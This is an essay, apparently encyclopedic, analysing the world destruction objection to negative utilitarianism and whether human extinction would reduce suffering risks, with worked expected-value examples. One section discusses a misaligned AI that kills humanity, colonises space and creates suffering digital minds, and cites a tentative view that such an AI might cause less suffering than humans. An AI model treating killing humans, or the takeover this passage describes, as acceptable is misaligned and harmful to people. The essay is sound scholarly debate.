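Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. He also thinks the theory implies that your mother's death would be about as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live out her days in constant bliss. Her family's grief would make little difference, since they would grieve whenever she died. On his reading, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives, so governments should copy failed states instead of France or Germany.

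The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* replies that these views recognise no positive value, so an earlier death could be less bad but never good. Even that holds only when the death is considered in isolation, because one person's life can prevent a great deal of suffering in others. The critique adds that classical utilitarianism has similar implications. Some people will have more suffering than happiness in the rest of their lives, so on that theory their murder would be good, other things being equal.

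This last reply only partly shows that the two views face the same problem, because classical utilitarianism has the implication for some people, whereas a negative utilitarian who counts only experiences must accept it for practically everyone. Another of the Center's examples is a closer match. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be very good if your mother died and enough blissful beings replaced her, each living alone in a simulation. It also implies that this would still be good if someone tortured her first, provided that the torture somehow produced enough extra bliss.

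Ord says he will argue only against negative utilitarianism's asymmetry between suffering and happiness, not against its utilitarian part. But the asymmetry alone doesn't oblige anyone to destroy the world. That duty arises when we add the utilitarian rule that we must always produce the best outcome, which Ord doesn't dispute. The Center similarly says that people can combine the asymmetry with values that prohibit destroying the world, and cites Clark Wolf, Jamie Mayerfeld and Magnus Vinding as examples.

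### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson (2019) gives the most thorough reply to Smart's argument in *The world destruction argument*. He asks whether negative utilitarianism is any more vulnerable to such objections than its traditional rival, classical utilitarianism. He treats both as theories of right action and takes the negative one in its absolute form. He collects five arguments from earlier writers, each describing a situation in which one of the theories would make it right to kill everyone.

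| Knutsson's name for the case | Situation | Theory that permits the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | The world is a paradise, but some suffering remains, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | The future would contain more negative than positive well-being | Traditional |
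| Suboptimal Earth | Someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The world is a paradise with no suffering, but replacements would have slightly more well-being in total | Traditional |

The replacement cases date back to at least 1984, when Dale Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seems to permit painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people replace them. Knutsson says philosophers have barely mentioned that argument since, but still cite the one against negative utilitarianism.

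In some situations, only traditional utilitarianism requires killing everyone. Suppose that if we survive, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Someone could instead kill us and create a larger population with 2,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, including any suffering from the killing itself. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 900 to 1,500, so a traditional utilitarian must kill us if these are the only two options. A negative utilitarian must not, because suffering would rise from 100 to 500.

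J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only if he thought sentient beings were mostly or inevitably more miserable than happy. But Knutsson points out that even if everyone alive today were happy, a traditional utilitarian would still have to kill them if their future or their descendants' would be bad enough, or if their replacements would be happier.

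### Are the two cases really alike?

Defenders of traditional utilitarianism can say that their theory recommends killing everyone only in certain circumstances. Knutsson replies that the same is true of negative utilitarianism, as the figures above illustrate. The defenders can add that such circumstances are rarer for the traditional theory, but Knutsson finds this claim too unclear to assess until somebody explains how to count possible situations.

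How much we would lose might also matter. Knutsson argues that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall, so little would be lost if they ceased to exist. Part of his evidence is a set of ratings of American farm animals' lives, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Norwood gave cows raised for meat a 6 and Shields gave them a 2. Their respective scores were −8 and −7 for hens in cages, and 3 and −8 for chickens raised for meat. Knutsson calls these ratings judgment calls, and they are weak evidence when two experts differ by 11 points on chickens raised for meat, one of the most numerous farm animals. A low enough estimate of the value of life on Earth would also give a traditional utilitarian a reason for elimination, so it would not favour the negative theory.

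Traditional utilitarians can also try to make replacement attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines wiser and happier successors, beginning with genetically improved humans and ending with a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. He asks why we would not step down in their favour. He may mean a gradual and peaceful succession, and as far as Knutsson knows, he has never defended killing everyone to make room. Negative utilitarians can likewise describe the torture that future people will otherwise endure and ask why we should not step down to spare them.

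Knutsson thinks his strongest point is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. We put injured animals out of their misery, and a police officer may shoot a man who is about to murder someone. Killing to create extra happiness seems to have no such excuse. The contrast is real, but these examples differ greatly from the case of Smart's ruler. The animal is killed for its own sake, and the gunman has made himself a threat, whereas most of the ruler's victims want to live and threaten nobody. In Paradise with Suffering, the ruler kills billions of flourishing people to prevent perhaps one mild pain. That does not seem much more excusable than killing them to make room for happier people.

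Knutsson would go further and deny that there is any positive well-being to create. In his own experiences, including those usually counted among the best moments of a life, he finds relief and sometimes excitement about what comes next, but nothing he would call better than neutral. If he is right about everyone, replacement can only match an empty world or add suffering to it. He concedes that people who describe their experiences differently may just disagree with him about how to classify those experiences, and that he does not know what more to say to them.

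### Would it ever be the best thing to do?

Utilitarians often respond to examples in which their theory recommends a terrible act by saying that the act would never be best in real life. This response helps traditional utilitarianism more than negative utilitarianism only if real opportunities to do good by killing everyone are less likely to arise under the traditional theory. Knutsson thinks the likelihoods are roughly equal, though he claims only that the difference critics assume is not obvious.

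Many of the practical considerations apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism, including the need to cooperate with people who have other values. One unusual argument, which either theory can use, relies on decision theories that treat your choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. A very large universe would probably contain many agents who face comparable choices. Someone who decides to kill everyone on her planet should therefore think it more likely that others will do things she would hate. If enough is at stake elsewhere, the expected harm from those actions could outweigh the good she expects to do at home.

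Knutsson also doubts that killing all humans would be much easier than killing and replacing them, partly because he thinks every method of killing all humans without replacing them would face great obstacles. He cites the researcher Brian Tomasik's view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, is the most likely technological cause of complete extinction. Such a system might create vast numbers of sentient beings as it expanded beyond Earth. This would give a negative utilitarian a reason not to use it, while a traditional utilitarian who was confident of the system's values might have a reason to use it.

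Another standard defence is indirect utilitarianism, which judges actions by the utilitarian standard but advises people not to apply it in everyday decisions. On this view, we do more good if we develop a firm disposition not to kill. Knutsson answers that killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results, whatever our dispositions. It might also be best for a few people, such as presidents, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances. And if we should ever calculate, it seems we should do so when deciding the fate of the whole world. Negative utilitarians can also recommend good dispositions for the same reasons, so the defence does not favour other forms of utilitarianism over theirs.

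### What follows if the two objections are equally strong?

Knutsson concludes that nobody should choose traditional utilitarianism over negative utilitarianism because of arguments about killing everyone, unless they can explain why their own theory handles those arguments better. He does not claim that the replacement objection refutes traditional utilitarianism, or that negative utilitarianism survives Smart's objection. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, similarly grants that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and that they therefore have little force when we compare the two.

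A reader who finds both implications monstrous can reject both theories. Knutsson expects his comparison to apply to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and even to some theories that combine pursuing good outcomes with virtues such as courage. The comparison doesn't apply to someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed, because she can condemn both Smart's ruler and the replacer for violating that right.

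The comparison also does not answer one part of Smart's complaint. When the ruler fires, he kills everybody and leaves the world empty. Knutsson deliberately concentrates on the killing, since critics usually portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics. But the replacer leaves behind a populated and happy world, and someone who agrees with Chappell that utopia is better than a void will think this difference matters a great deal. She could condemn the two killings equally and still find the negative theory's ranking of outcomes much harder to accept.

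### From "better" to "obligatory"

Smart's argument relies on the principle that we must do whatever leads to the best outcome, which many people reject for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a familiar example Knutsson mentions, a doctor can kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Most of us think it would be better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse, but still think the doctor must not kill her. If the patient has a right that the doctor may not violate for the sake of a better outcome, then so do the billions of people the ruler's weapon would kill.

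An absolute constraint on killing rules out a duty to destroy the world. A constraint that gives way when enough is at stake might not, because s-risks involve such enormous numbers. Suppose someone thinks it permissible to kill one person only if this saves at least 1,000 others from a fate just as bad. By that standard, killing eight billion people would have to save eight trillion. If she multiplies numbers by probabilities, a one in 1,000 chance of torment for ten quadrillion beings counts as torment for ten trillion, which is enough. She could resist this conclusion by refusing to weigh certain killings against mere chances, or by doubting that the killing would remove the danger. Anyone whose constraint has a threshold faces this problem, whether or not she puts suffering first, as long as she thinks that torment on such a scale would be terrible.

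A right not to be killed protects people from the ruler, but it does not show that anyone must keep humanity going. A person who lets Crisp's asteroid hit the Earth kills nobody, so condemning her requires a duty to rescue or the judgment that the future was worth saving. The same is true of a last generation that chooses not to have children.

Duty-based views avoid the argument at an earlier step, because they need not rank worlds at all. Popper seems to have held such a view. The Center for Reducing Suffering agrees with Ord that Popper was not a utilitarian, but rejects Ord's report that Popper meant the reduction of suffering only as a rule of thumb. Popper called his three principles the most important ones of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics", and wrote that we must consider the fight against suffering a duty, while caring for other people's happiness is a privilege confined to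 their close friends. On his view, a man in pain makes an appeal for help, and a ruler who kills him against his will does not answer that appeal. A duty-based view no longer avoids the argument if we restate the duty as one to minimise total suffering by any means.

Some people appeal to virtue instead, saying that a kind and honest person would not kill others to spare them pain. Critics reply that someone who believed death was a mercy might not see killing as unkind or as a betrayal. The appeal works only if kindness includes respect for what other people want, as it ordinarily does.

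### Häyry's second need

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to build that respect into negative utilitarianism itself. His version gives no moral weight to anything positive. He recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and holds that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first and independent of it. To determine whether anyone has a duty, he asks a series of questions about a practice or event and the individual or group it affects.

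1. Does it frustrate a fundamental need?
2. Can those affected direct their own lives, individually or as a group?
3. Do they accept the frustration? If they do, nobody has a duty to prevent it.
4. If they don't accept it, can they avoid it by themselves? If so, it would be prudent to do so, but they have no moral duty.
5. If they need help, would helping them frustrate the fundamental needs of others? If not, somebody has a duty to help. If so, the theory gives no final answer, and we must examine the case using other moral considerations.

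Häyry calls the last provision a deferral clause. It stops people from simply adding up frustrations and choosing the smallest total, and he admits that this takes his theory outside standard utilitarianism.

Häyry then applies the questions to extinction. Continued existence frustrates humanity's needs, and if everyone agreed to end it by their own choices, doing so would be rational. But the case stops at the fourth question, so humanity would have no moral duty to die out. If humanity chooses to continue, the case stops at the third question, and nobody has a duty to push what he calls the Big Red Button. People who disagree may decide about their own lives but not for others. He is also reluctant to end the existence of other animals, because they avoid death and may have an instinctive will to survive that we should respect.

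The step in which humanity accepts its own suffering is questionable, because the people who will suffer most may not be among those who accept it, and many of them do not exist yet. Häyry does count future people when he discusses having children, arguing that would-be parents have a strong but not final duty not to have children because they would frustrate the needs of the children they create. If he counted future people in the same way when he discussed extinction, the case would reach the fifth question and end in deferral. The theory would then neither require anyone to push the button nor establish that pushing it was wrong.

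Akerma argues in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* that the reform is unnecessary. He says suffering in the usual sense already includes the distress of losing control over one's life, so negative utilitarians can object to violations of autonomy without making autonomy a separate value. He accuses Häyry of setting up a straw man by treating suffering as physical pain alone. That seems unfair, since Häyry writes repeatedly of pain and anguish. Their real disagreement is about violations of autonomy that nobody notices.

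Akerma imagines that he is suffering alone on a desert island and has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. Somebody kills him instantly out of pity. Akerma says the killing has harmed no one if nobody ever finds out. He reaches the same conclusion about a scientist who makes the Earth vanish in a thousandth of a second, because a preference needs someone who has it, and everyone who wanted to live would be gone before they could notice the loss. It follows that killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than instantly wiping out the human race, since the robbery leaves behind people who are affected.

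Akerma calls this result grotesquely counterintuitive but defends it. He says that intuitions come from moral commonplaces, which change. He would not press the button himself, because he would fear that it might not work and because he could not overcome his drive to survive. If humanity decided to die out, he thinks it should do so by agreeing not to have children, and he opposes forcing anyone to remain childless.

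Akerma's commentary describes the choice between the two theories clearly, but it gives little reason to prefer his own. Häyry set out to explain why the islander's wish matters even if frustrating it causes no distress, and Akerma answers by assuming that only conscious distress matters. Häyry, in turn, assumes without argument that autonomy has independent weight. Someone who thinks the islander was wronged has a reason to side with Häyry, and much of his theory's appeal comes from that judgment.

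### Ajantaival's three questions

Teo Ajantaival addresses the hardest version of the problem to escape. He considers minimalist views on which only experiences matter and the rightness of an act depends entirely on its outcome. These views leave out rights, frustrated preferences that go unnoticed, and any value in autonomy itself. The Center for Reducing Suffering draws on his distinction between what such a view implies in theory and in practice, which he uses to separate three questions.

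Ajantaival gives the usual minimalist answer that an empty world would be perfect, but no more so than an untroubled populated one. He then asks whether the best outcome for any hypothetical world would come from pressing a button that ended it at once. He again answers yes if the world contains anything bad, even if it is a near-perfect paradise spoiled by one brief moment of trouble.

He suspects that our horror at the button comes partly from a preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, he supposes that nothing exists and that you could create the world exactly as it would be from the moment when the button would have ended it. As in Vinding's example of isolated lives, everyone in this world lives in a separate simulation. For someone who cares only about outcomes, refusing to create it is equivalent to pressing the button.

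The test is useful for comparing outcomes, but it can't rebut Smart's objection. Refusing to create a world kills no one and overrides no one's wishes, because nobody exists yet. Ajantaival's version of the example therefore removes the feature that made the ruler's act look wicked. Someone might agree that we need not create a world with a terrible flaw and still think it monstrous to destroy one.

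He also compares minimalism with views on which enough happiness can make up for any suffering. A classical utilitarian who counts only positive pleasure as good must give zero value to a paradise whose inhabitants enjoy complete peace forever but no pleasure beyond that. A world with 1,000 units of intense bliss that ends in a hell of 900 units of suffering has a total value of 100, so she must prefer it to the paradise. Ajantaival finds this much worse than a painless end to everything.

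Other theories also imply that one should press the button in some surprising cases. If a world's future happiness and suffering balance exactly, even at a million units each, one additional pinprick makes the total negative. Anyone who only adds up experiences must then prefer an immediate end to a future with that pinprick. Like Knutsson's comparisons, these help a minimalist against a classical utilitarian, but they don't reassure someone who would trust neither of them with the button.

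Ajantaival denies that minimalists should try to empty the actual world, if necessary by force. He argues that a theory about outcomes requires us to compare the expected effects of our acts across all places and times, not to pursue one ideal final state at any risk. People easily overlook this difference. In one study he cites, participants preferred helping 225 of 300 people to helping 230 of 920, although most agreed on reflection that the larger number should count. Ending all suffering on Earth may appeal to people for a similar reason, even if slightly reducing the risk of suffering elsewhere would prevent far more. He recommends that minimalists treat nonviolence as practically absolute, since attempts at coercion could provoke conflict and make the worst outcomes more likely.

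The word "practically" matters because the prohibition depends on what violence would lead to. It would not apply in Smart's hypothetical example, where the weapon is certain to work, and Ajantaival accepts this. His answer should reassure people who worry about how minimalists will behave, but not those who think the ruler's act would be wrong even if it succeeded.

### Does the victim lose anything?

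Readers of Ajantaival's chapter raised a different objection. If only bad experiences matter, painless killing seems to be in the victim's interest, as Smart had said. One reader found it repugnant to think that the murderers of young children in an atrocity probably did them a favour. Even if the murders are wrong on this view because of their wider effects, the murderers no longer seem to have wronged the children.

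Vinding answered that the Epicureans also denied that being dead is bad for the person who has died, and that philosophers still defend this position. Another reader replied that the minimalist claim is stronger, because Epicureans say that death does not harm you, whereas on the minimalist view survival does. He imagined a bystander who watches a child drown in a shallow pond and says that rescue would be against the child's interests, because even a normal life contains more suffering than the drowning.

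Minimalists can reply, as Vinding does, that the bystander ought to help because the child may prevent much suffering in other people's lives and everyone benefits from strong norms of rescue. Vinding adds that classical utilitarianism also favours letting a child drown, other things being equal, if the rest of her life would contain slightly more suffering than happiness. Neither point answers the objection, which was about what is good for the child. The reasons for rescue concern other people, and classical utilitarians can at least say that most drowning children have a great deal to lose.

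Vinding's better suggestion is that minimalists need not judge each experience in isolation. Years of painful effort might be worse for someone if death prevents her from reaching the goal she was working towards. Preference-based minimalists can also count her frustrated wish to live. Either approach lets a minimalist say that the ruler does something terrible to most of his victims. But neither guarantees that killing them is wrong, because a minimalist who only adds up bads still has to weigh those billions of deaths against all the suffering and frustration that would follow if humanity survived.

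## Would human extinction reduce suffering risks?

Human extinction probably wouldn't leave the world empty, and whatever came next might contain more suffering than humans would have caused. This casts doubt on the third premise of the argument from s-risks to extinction, which gives extinction a value of zero because nothing bad would remain. Whether extinction would reduce suffering depends on animals, other civilisations and artificial intelligence.

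### What would survive us?

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, explains that the effect of human extinction on suffering risks depends on its cause. They wrote as a "red team", a group that agrees in advance to attack a claim. The worst asteroid impacts, or wars fought with future weapons, might destroy all life on Earth. Extreme climate change or a nuclear winter, like the engineered pandemic considered earlier, would more likely spare many animals, such as marine fish, Arctic birds and small crustaceans. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might kill everybody and keep operating.

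Wild vertebrates alone outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, according to an estimate cited in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz). So far, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which has reduced their numbers. If we disappeared, factory farming would end, but forests and grasslands would probably spread over our fields and cities, and wild populations would grow. For anyone who thinks most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, that growth counts against extinction.

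Humans might also learn to improve wild animals' lives, as they already do in a small way by vaccinating some against rabies. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, considers this one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. But he doubts that we would do it. Conservationists would resist, as would governments that want forests to store carbon, and even many ethical vegans dislike intervening in nature. We might also build AI systems without feelings that could do the work after we are gone.

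Humans could help wild animals on Earth, but they could also spread wildlife to other planets or run simulations of it. DiGiovanni supposes a one in a million chance of this happening on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wild animals, enough to cancel the benefit of helping every animal on Earth. He chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends entirely on them. With a chance of one in a billion, the expected extra suffering would be a thousandth of an Earth's worth.

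Animals left on Earth would not by themselves amount to an s-risk. Animals have lived here for more than half a billion years, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that they may live here for another 500 million. Nature might therefore roughly double the suffering that has already occurred on Earth. That would make the value of extinction negative, but an s-risk involves far more suffering than that, and would probably require someone to settle other planets or create enormous numbers of minds.

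### Who might take our place?

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth while it is still habitable, and extraterrestrials could settle the part of space we would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of us to prefer what our own descendants would do. They reason that the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of human brains, so our descendants are more likely to share them. Several readers of a draft of the article disagreed because they expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human.

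DiGiovanni points out that we have only one species to generalise from, and that its record is mixed. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they plan their violence more than other primates do. Other intelligent species would probably develop concern for strangers too if ours grew out of a tendency to cooperate that evolution favours, but they might not if it came from unusual features of a few human cultures.

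If humans went extinct, a civilization that later took our place would have less room to do harm than we would. A new species on Earth would need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and alien settlers might need billions to get here, so neither could reach as much of the universe as humans could by starting soon. If aliens are already spreading, though, human survival creates a risk that we will meet them. One reader of Pilz and colleagues' article suggested that either side might enslave or oppress the other, and cited European colonialism as a precedent. Our extinction would prevent that, but it would also leave the aliens free to treat the rest of our region of space as they liked.

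A misaligned AI that killed us would immediately take our place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a system would probably colonise space. It might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and, having no interest in their welfare, let them suffer whenever that was convenient. This would be an incidental s-risk. They conclude that people with nearly any moral view should prefer a future shaped by human values, and that preventing extinction by AI probably looks good even to those otherwise sceptical about preventing extinction.

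That confidence seems too high. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. One possible reason came up in the discussion below his critique. Threatening to torture simulated people works only against someone who cares about them, so a compassionate civilisation gives its enemies a reason to create suffering that an indifferent machine would not. Pilz and colleagues add that if an AI with no feelings ended all life and created no minds that could suffer, this would be better, on some suffering-focused views, than letting humans spread suffering through the galaxy. The disagreement is mainly about how often an indifferent AI would find it useful to create minds that suffer, and nobody has evidence about that.

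### How bad would the successors have to be?

The figures used earlier can show when successors would reverse the ranking. With suffering weighted ten times as heavily as happiness (w = 10), survival was worth −55, so extinction looked better at zero. Now suppose that successors follow human extinction with a probability of 0.5. Their future has no good outcomes, and there is a 0.2 chance that it contains an s-risk outcome of the same size as ours, 100 units of suffering. If the successors appear, their future is worth

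−0.2 × 10 × 100 = −200,

and extinction is therefore worth

0.5 × (−200) = −100.

Extinction is now the worse prospect, even for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness. The two prospects are equally bad when the probability of successors is 55/200, or 0.275. If the probability is lower, that person should still consider extinction the better prospect.

DiGiovanni generalises the condition. Let p be the probability that others colonise space after we die out, and let x be how many times worse their colonisation would be than ours. A person who thinks human colonisation would be bad should consider extinction worse only if x is greater than 1/p. In the example, x is about 3.6 and 1/p is 2, so the condition holds. If the others' colonisation were only as bad as ours, x would be 1, and extinction would be better unless they were certain to colonise space.

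Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is about 30 per cent, so successors would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as us for extinction to be the worse outcome. Their formula makes that hard to achieve. It assumes that non-human colonisers would produce a worse ratio of good to bad than humans would, but no larger a total of the two, because many of their concerns would be neutral to us. On the figures above, with suffering already weighted, a human future contains 45 units of good and 100 of bad, for a total of 145 and a net value of −55. Under this assumption, successors could at worst produce 145 units of bad and no good. A 30 per cent chance of that is worth −43.5, which is better than the human future's −55. The successors in the worked example did 200 units of harm, more than the formula permits.

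So this consideration can greatly weaken a pessimist's preference for extinction without reversing it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only that pessimists should regard efforts to prevent extinction as less bad than they had thought. For someone who counts only suffering, the formula can never make extinction the worse prospect, because in it the successors can do at most as much harm as we would. To consider extinction worse, she would need a particular reason to expect the successors to be crueller or more careless than humans, or to spread further.

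Successors matter to optimists too. At w = 1, survival was worth 35. The successors in the example would be worth −20 if they appeared, so a 0.5 chance of them makes extinction worth −10 and increases the advantage of survival from 35 to 45. If the successors would instead lead good lives, extinction would be a smaller loss to an optimist than extinction without successors.

### Would our descendants do more good than harm?

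Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that human survival is probably good in itself on most views that judge outcomes by welfare. They first imagine present-day life, including farmed and wild animals, spread through space. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first weighting and a thousandth under the second, so the square root gives far more weight to small wild animals whose lives may be bad. They conclude that extrapolating from the present doesn't settle the question.

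Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful agents in the future will want. Those agents could share the values we would hold on reflection, care about things that are neutral to us, or want exactly what we find terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is by far the least likely. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no particular objection to flourishing life. They therefore expect future agents to put many more resources into creating minds designed for happiness than minds designed for agony. They admit that indifference can do enormous damage, as it does in factory farming, but think that a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of their suffering with little sacrifice.

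DiGiovanni first objects that this balance of happiness over agony would not reassure someone who thinks happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering. Even if space contained a thousand happy worlds for each world of torment, that person would still worry about the worlds of torment.

He also argues that although people in the future may well make better decisions than we would, because they will know more and have longer to think, the future they create won't necessarily be good. Any civilisation that lasts is likely to value its own existence and growth, since groups that don't value these things tend to disappear, and it may accept a great deal of suffering to achieve them. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would outweigh any increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong about farm animals, and digital minds could be even harder to sympathise with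 than animals.

Another of DiGiovanni's objections should trouble people who give suffering no special weight. Many who expect a good future think that value is complex, so a life of simple pleasure in a machine would lack most of what matters. But intense pain seems bad on its own. If a good future requires many things to go right at once, while a bad one requires only pain, most futures that fall short could contain plenty of bad and not much good. DiGiovanni accepts that the objection is weaker for anyone who thinks simple pleasures can cancel simple pains, and that a few ideal futures might still be good enough to outweigh the rest.

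Someone unsure whether extinction would reduce suffering risks might want to keep humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this "option value" is real but small. In their illustration, a suffering-focused person values space colonisation at −10 if good people control it and at −100 if indifferent people do. The good people could see that colonisation would be bad and stay home, which would raise the −10 to 0, but the indifferent people would go anyway, so the −100 would not change.

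Jacy Reese Anthis, who has reviewed the arguments about the value of human expansion, adds that the appeal to wise descendants assumes humanity will use its options well, which pessimists dispute. Expansion would also be hard to stop later, because nobody could recall all the self-copying probes once they had begun to spread between the stars.

### Could humans rescue others?

One argument aimed especially at suffering-focused readers is that the universe may already contain suffering that only a surviving humanity would relieve. Those suffering might include animals on other planets, or beings whose moral importance we have not yet recognised. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, thinks that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of the rest of nature on Earth and take responsibility for the wider cosmos.

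Brauner and Grosse-Holz put numbers on this and call them "wild guesses". They assume

- a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about;
- that 25 per cent of altruistic resources would then go to reducing what is bad for them;
- that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones, such as deliberate cruelty;
- that a unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

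They estimate that of every 100 units spent on altruism and cruelty together, about 2.5 would create suffering and about 5 would relieve it (20 per cent of 25 per cent of nearly all the rest). On these figures, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created. They call this an upper bound, because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of altruism to its opposite should be at most 10 to 1. Many well-meaning people might increase suffering by spreading life, and a suffering-focused person would count their efforts among those that create suffering. At 10 to 1, about 9 units create suffering and 4.5 relieve it, so the conclusion reverses. The two amounts are equal at 20 to 1, and nobody knows whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

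A more serious fault than the uncertain ratio is that the estimate counts only suffering that people set out to create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that some of the most discussed s-risks are side-effects of other aims, like the suffering of animals on farms or of digital minds used as tools. If such side-effects consumed even 3 of every 100 units that would otherwise have been harmless, the total harm in their version would rise to about 5.5 and exceed the relief. The possibility of rescue is still a reason for a suffering-focused person to be less sure that extinction would help, and DiGiovanni agrees that it counts in favour of survival, but it is not strong enough to show that survival would be better.

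### What is estimated and what is only judged

Anthis's review sets out the arguments on both sides and scores each by how strong he finds it. The hopeful arguments include humanity's record of progress and the fact that people more often intend good than harm. The opposing arguments include humanity's record of cruelty and the use of suffering as a threat. He also asks whether the beings who can suffer will have the power to protect themselves. A person in pain can often leave or demand help, but a caged hen can't, and a digital mind built as a tool might not be able to either.

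Anthis then combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different sets of personal scores, combined by different methods, gave each result, not how likely the future is to be bad. He warns against taking them too seriously and notes that several arguments draw on the same evidence, which is easy to count twice.

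A negative score for human expansion wouldn't show that extinction is better. Anthis includes what would happen without humans as one consideration, but finds it unclear whether it counts for or against expansion. He concludes that more effort should go into improving the quality of future lives and less into ensuring that there are many of them.

The numbers in this debate have very different foundations.

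| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wild vertebrates for each human | About 10,000 | Rough population estimate |
| Chance that others colonise space if humans die out | 30% | Guess by Brauner and Grosse-Holz |
| Chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about | 20% | Guess by the same authors |
| Altruistic spending for each unit spent on opposite aims | 40, or at most 10 | Guess by the same authors, and DiGiovanni's lower one |
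| How much worse successors would be than humans | No agreed figure | Judgment |
| Whether misaligned AI would cause more suffering than humans | No agreed figure | Judgment |

Only the first of these is supported by much observation, and even there the harder question is what the animals' lives are like. Whether a suffering-focused person ranks survival above extinction depends mostly on the others.

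### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most events that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill many people and leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a catastrophe could make the long-term future worse. Survivors competing for scarce resources might rush to build dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, before making them safe. They might also become less tolerant and less concerned about outsiders. Nobody fully understands why moral attitudes have improved in recent centuries, so we can't be confident that the improvement would resume after a collapse. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, and would treat a successful rebuilding as recovering most of the good that Earth's civilisation could have done.

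Rozendal (2019) also argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that we should expect catastrophes short of extinction to make the future worse. Work against pandemics or nuclear war could then be good even if the future is worse than extinction, because preventing many smaller catastrophes might matter more than preventing a rare extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate very roughly that preventing these smaller catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They add that much of this work promotes peace and international cooperation, which generally make the worst outcomes less likely.

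A small increase in s-risk among survivors can outweigh the supposed benefit of extinction. Take someone with w = 10 again and suppose, in her favour, that nothing bad would follow complete extinction. A catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody and a 90 per cent chance of leaving survivors. If the survivors' chance of an s-risk outcome stays at 10 per cent, the catastrophe raises the expected value of the future, by her standards, from −55 to −49.5. If their chance rises to 12 per cent, the expected value of a future with survivors is −76, and the overall expected value falls to about −68. The catastrophe makes things worse by her standards if the survivors' chance of an s-risk outcome exceeds about 10.6 per cent. These figures leave out the deaths and suffering in the catastrophe itself.

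Survivors might also be less likely to reach the stage at which s-risks become possible. DiGiovanni expects catastrophes to slightly reduce the chance that humanity ever develops the technology to colonise space, which a pessimist would count as a benefit. Lukas Gloor, quoted by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, tentatively thinks that the gains in peace and stability from preventing extinction don't make up for the greater chance of a future with cosmic stakes. DiGiovanni still opposes trying to raise the risk of extinction, and he considers it promising for suffering-focused people to prevent the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation. But he points out that someone who mainly wants more cooperation should usually promote it directly, since the projects that best prevent extinction are unlikely to be the best at promoting peace.

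### Can anyone tell which way the long run points?

Some philosophers think these uncertainties are too deep for guesses about probability to help. Long-term cluelessness is the view that we have no idea which of our actions would make the long-term future better or worse. This differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, where we can at least say that each side has an even chance. In the worked example, suppose the evidence supports only a range of probabilities for successors, from 0.1 to 0.5. Extinction is then worth anything from −20 to −100. Survival is worth −55, which falls within that range, so we have no reason to say which prospect is better.

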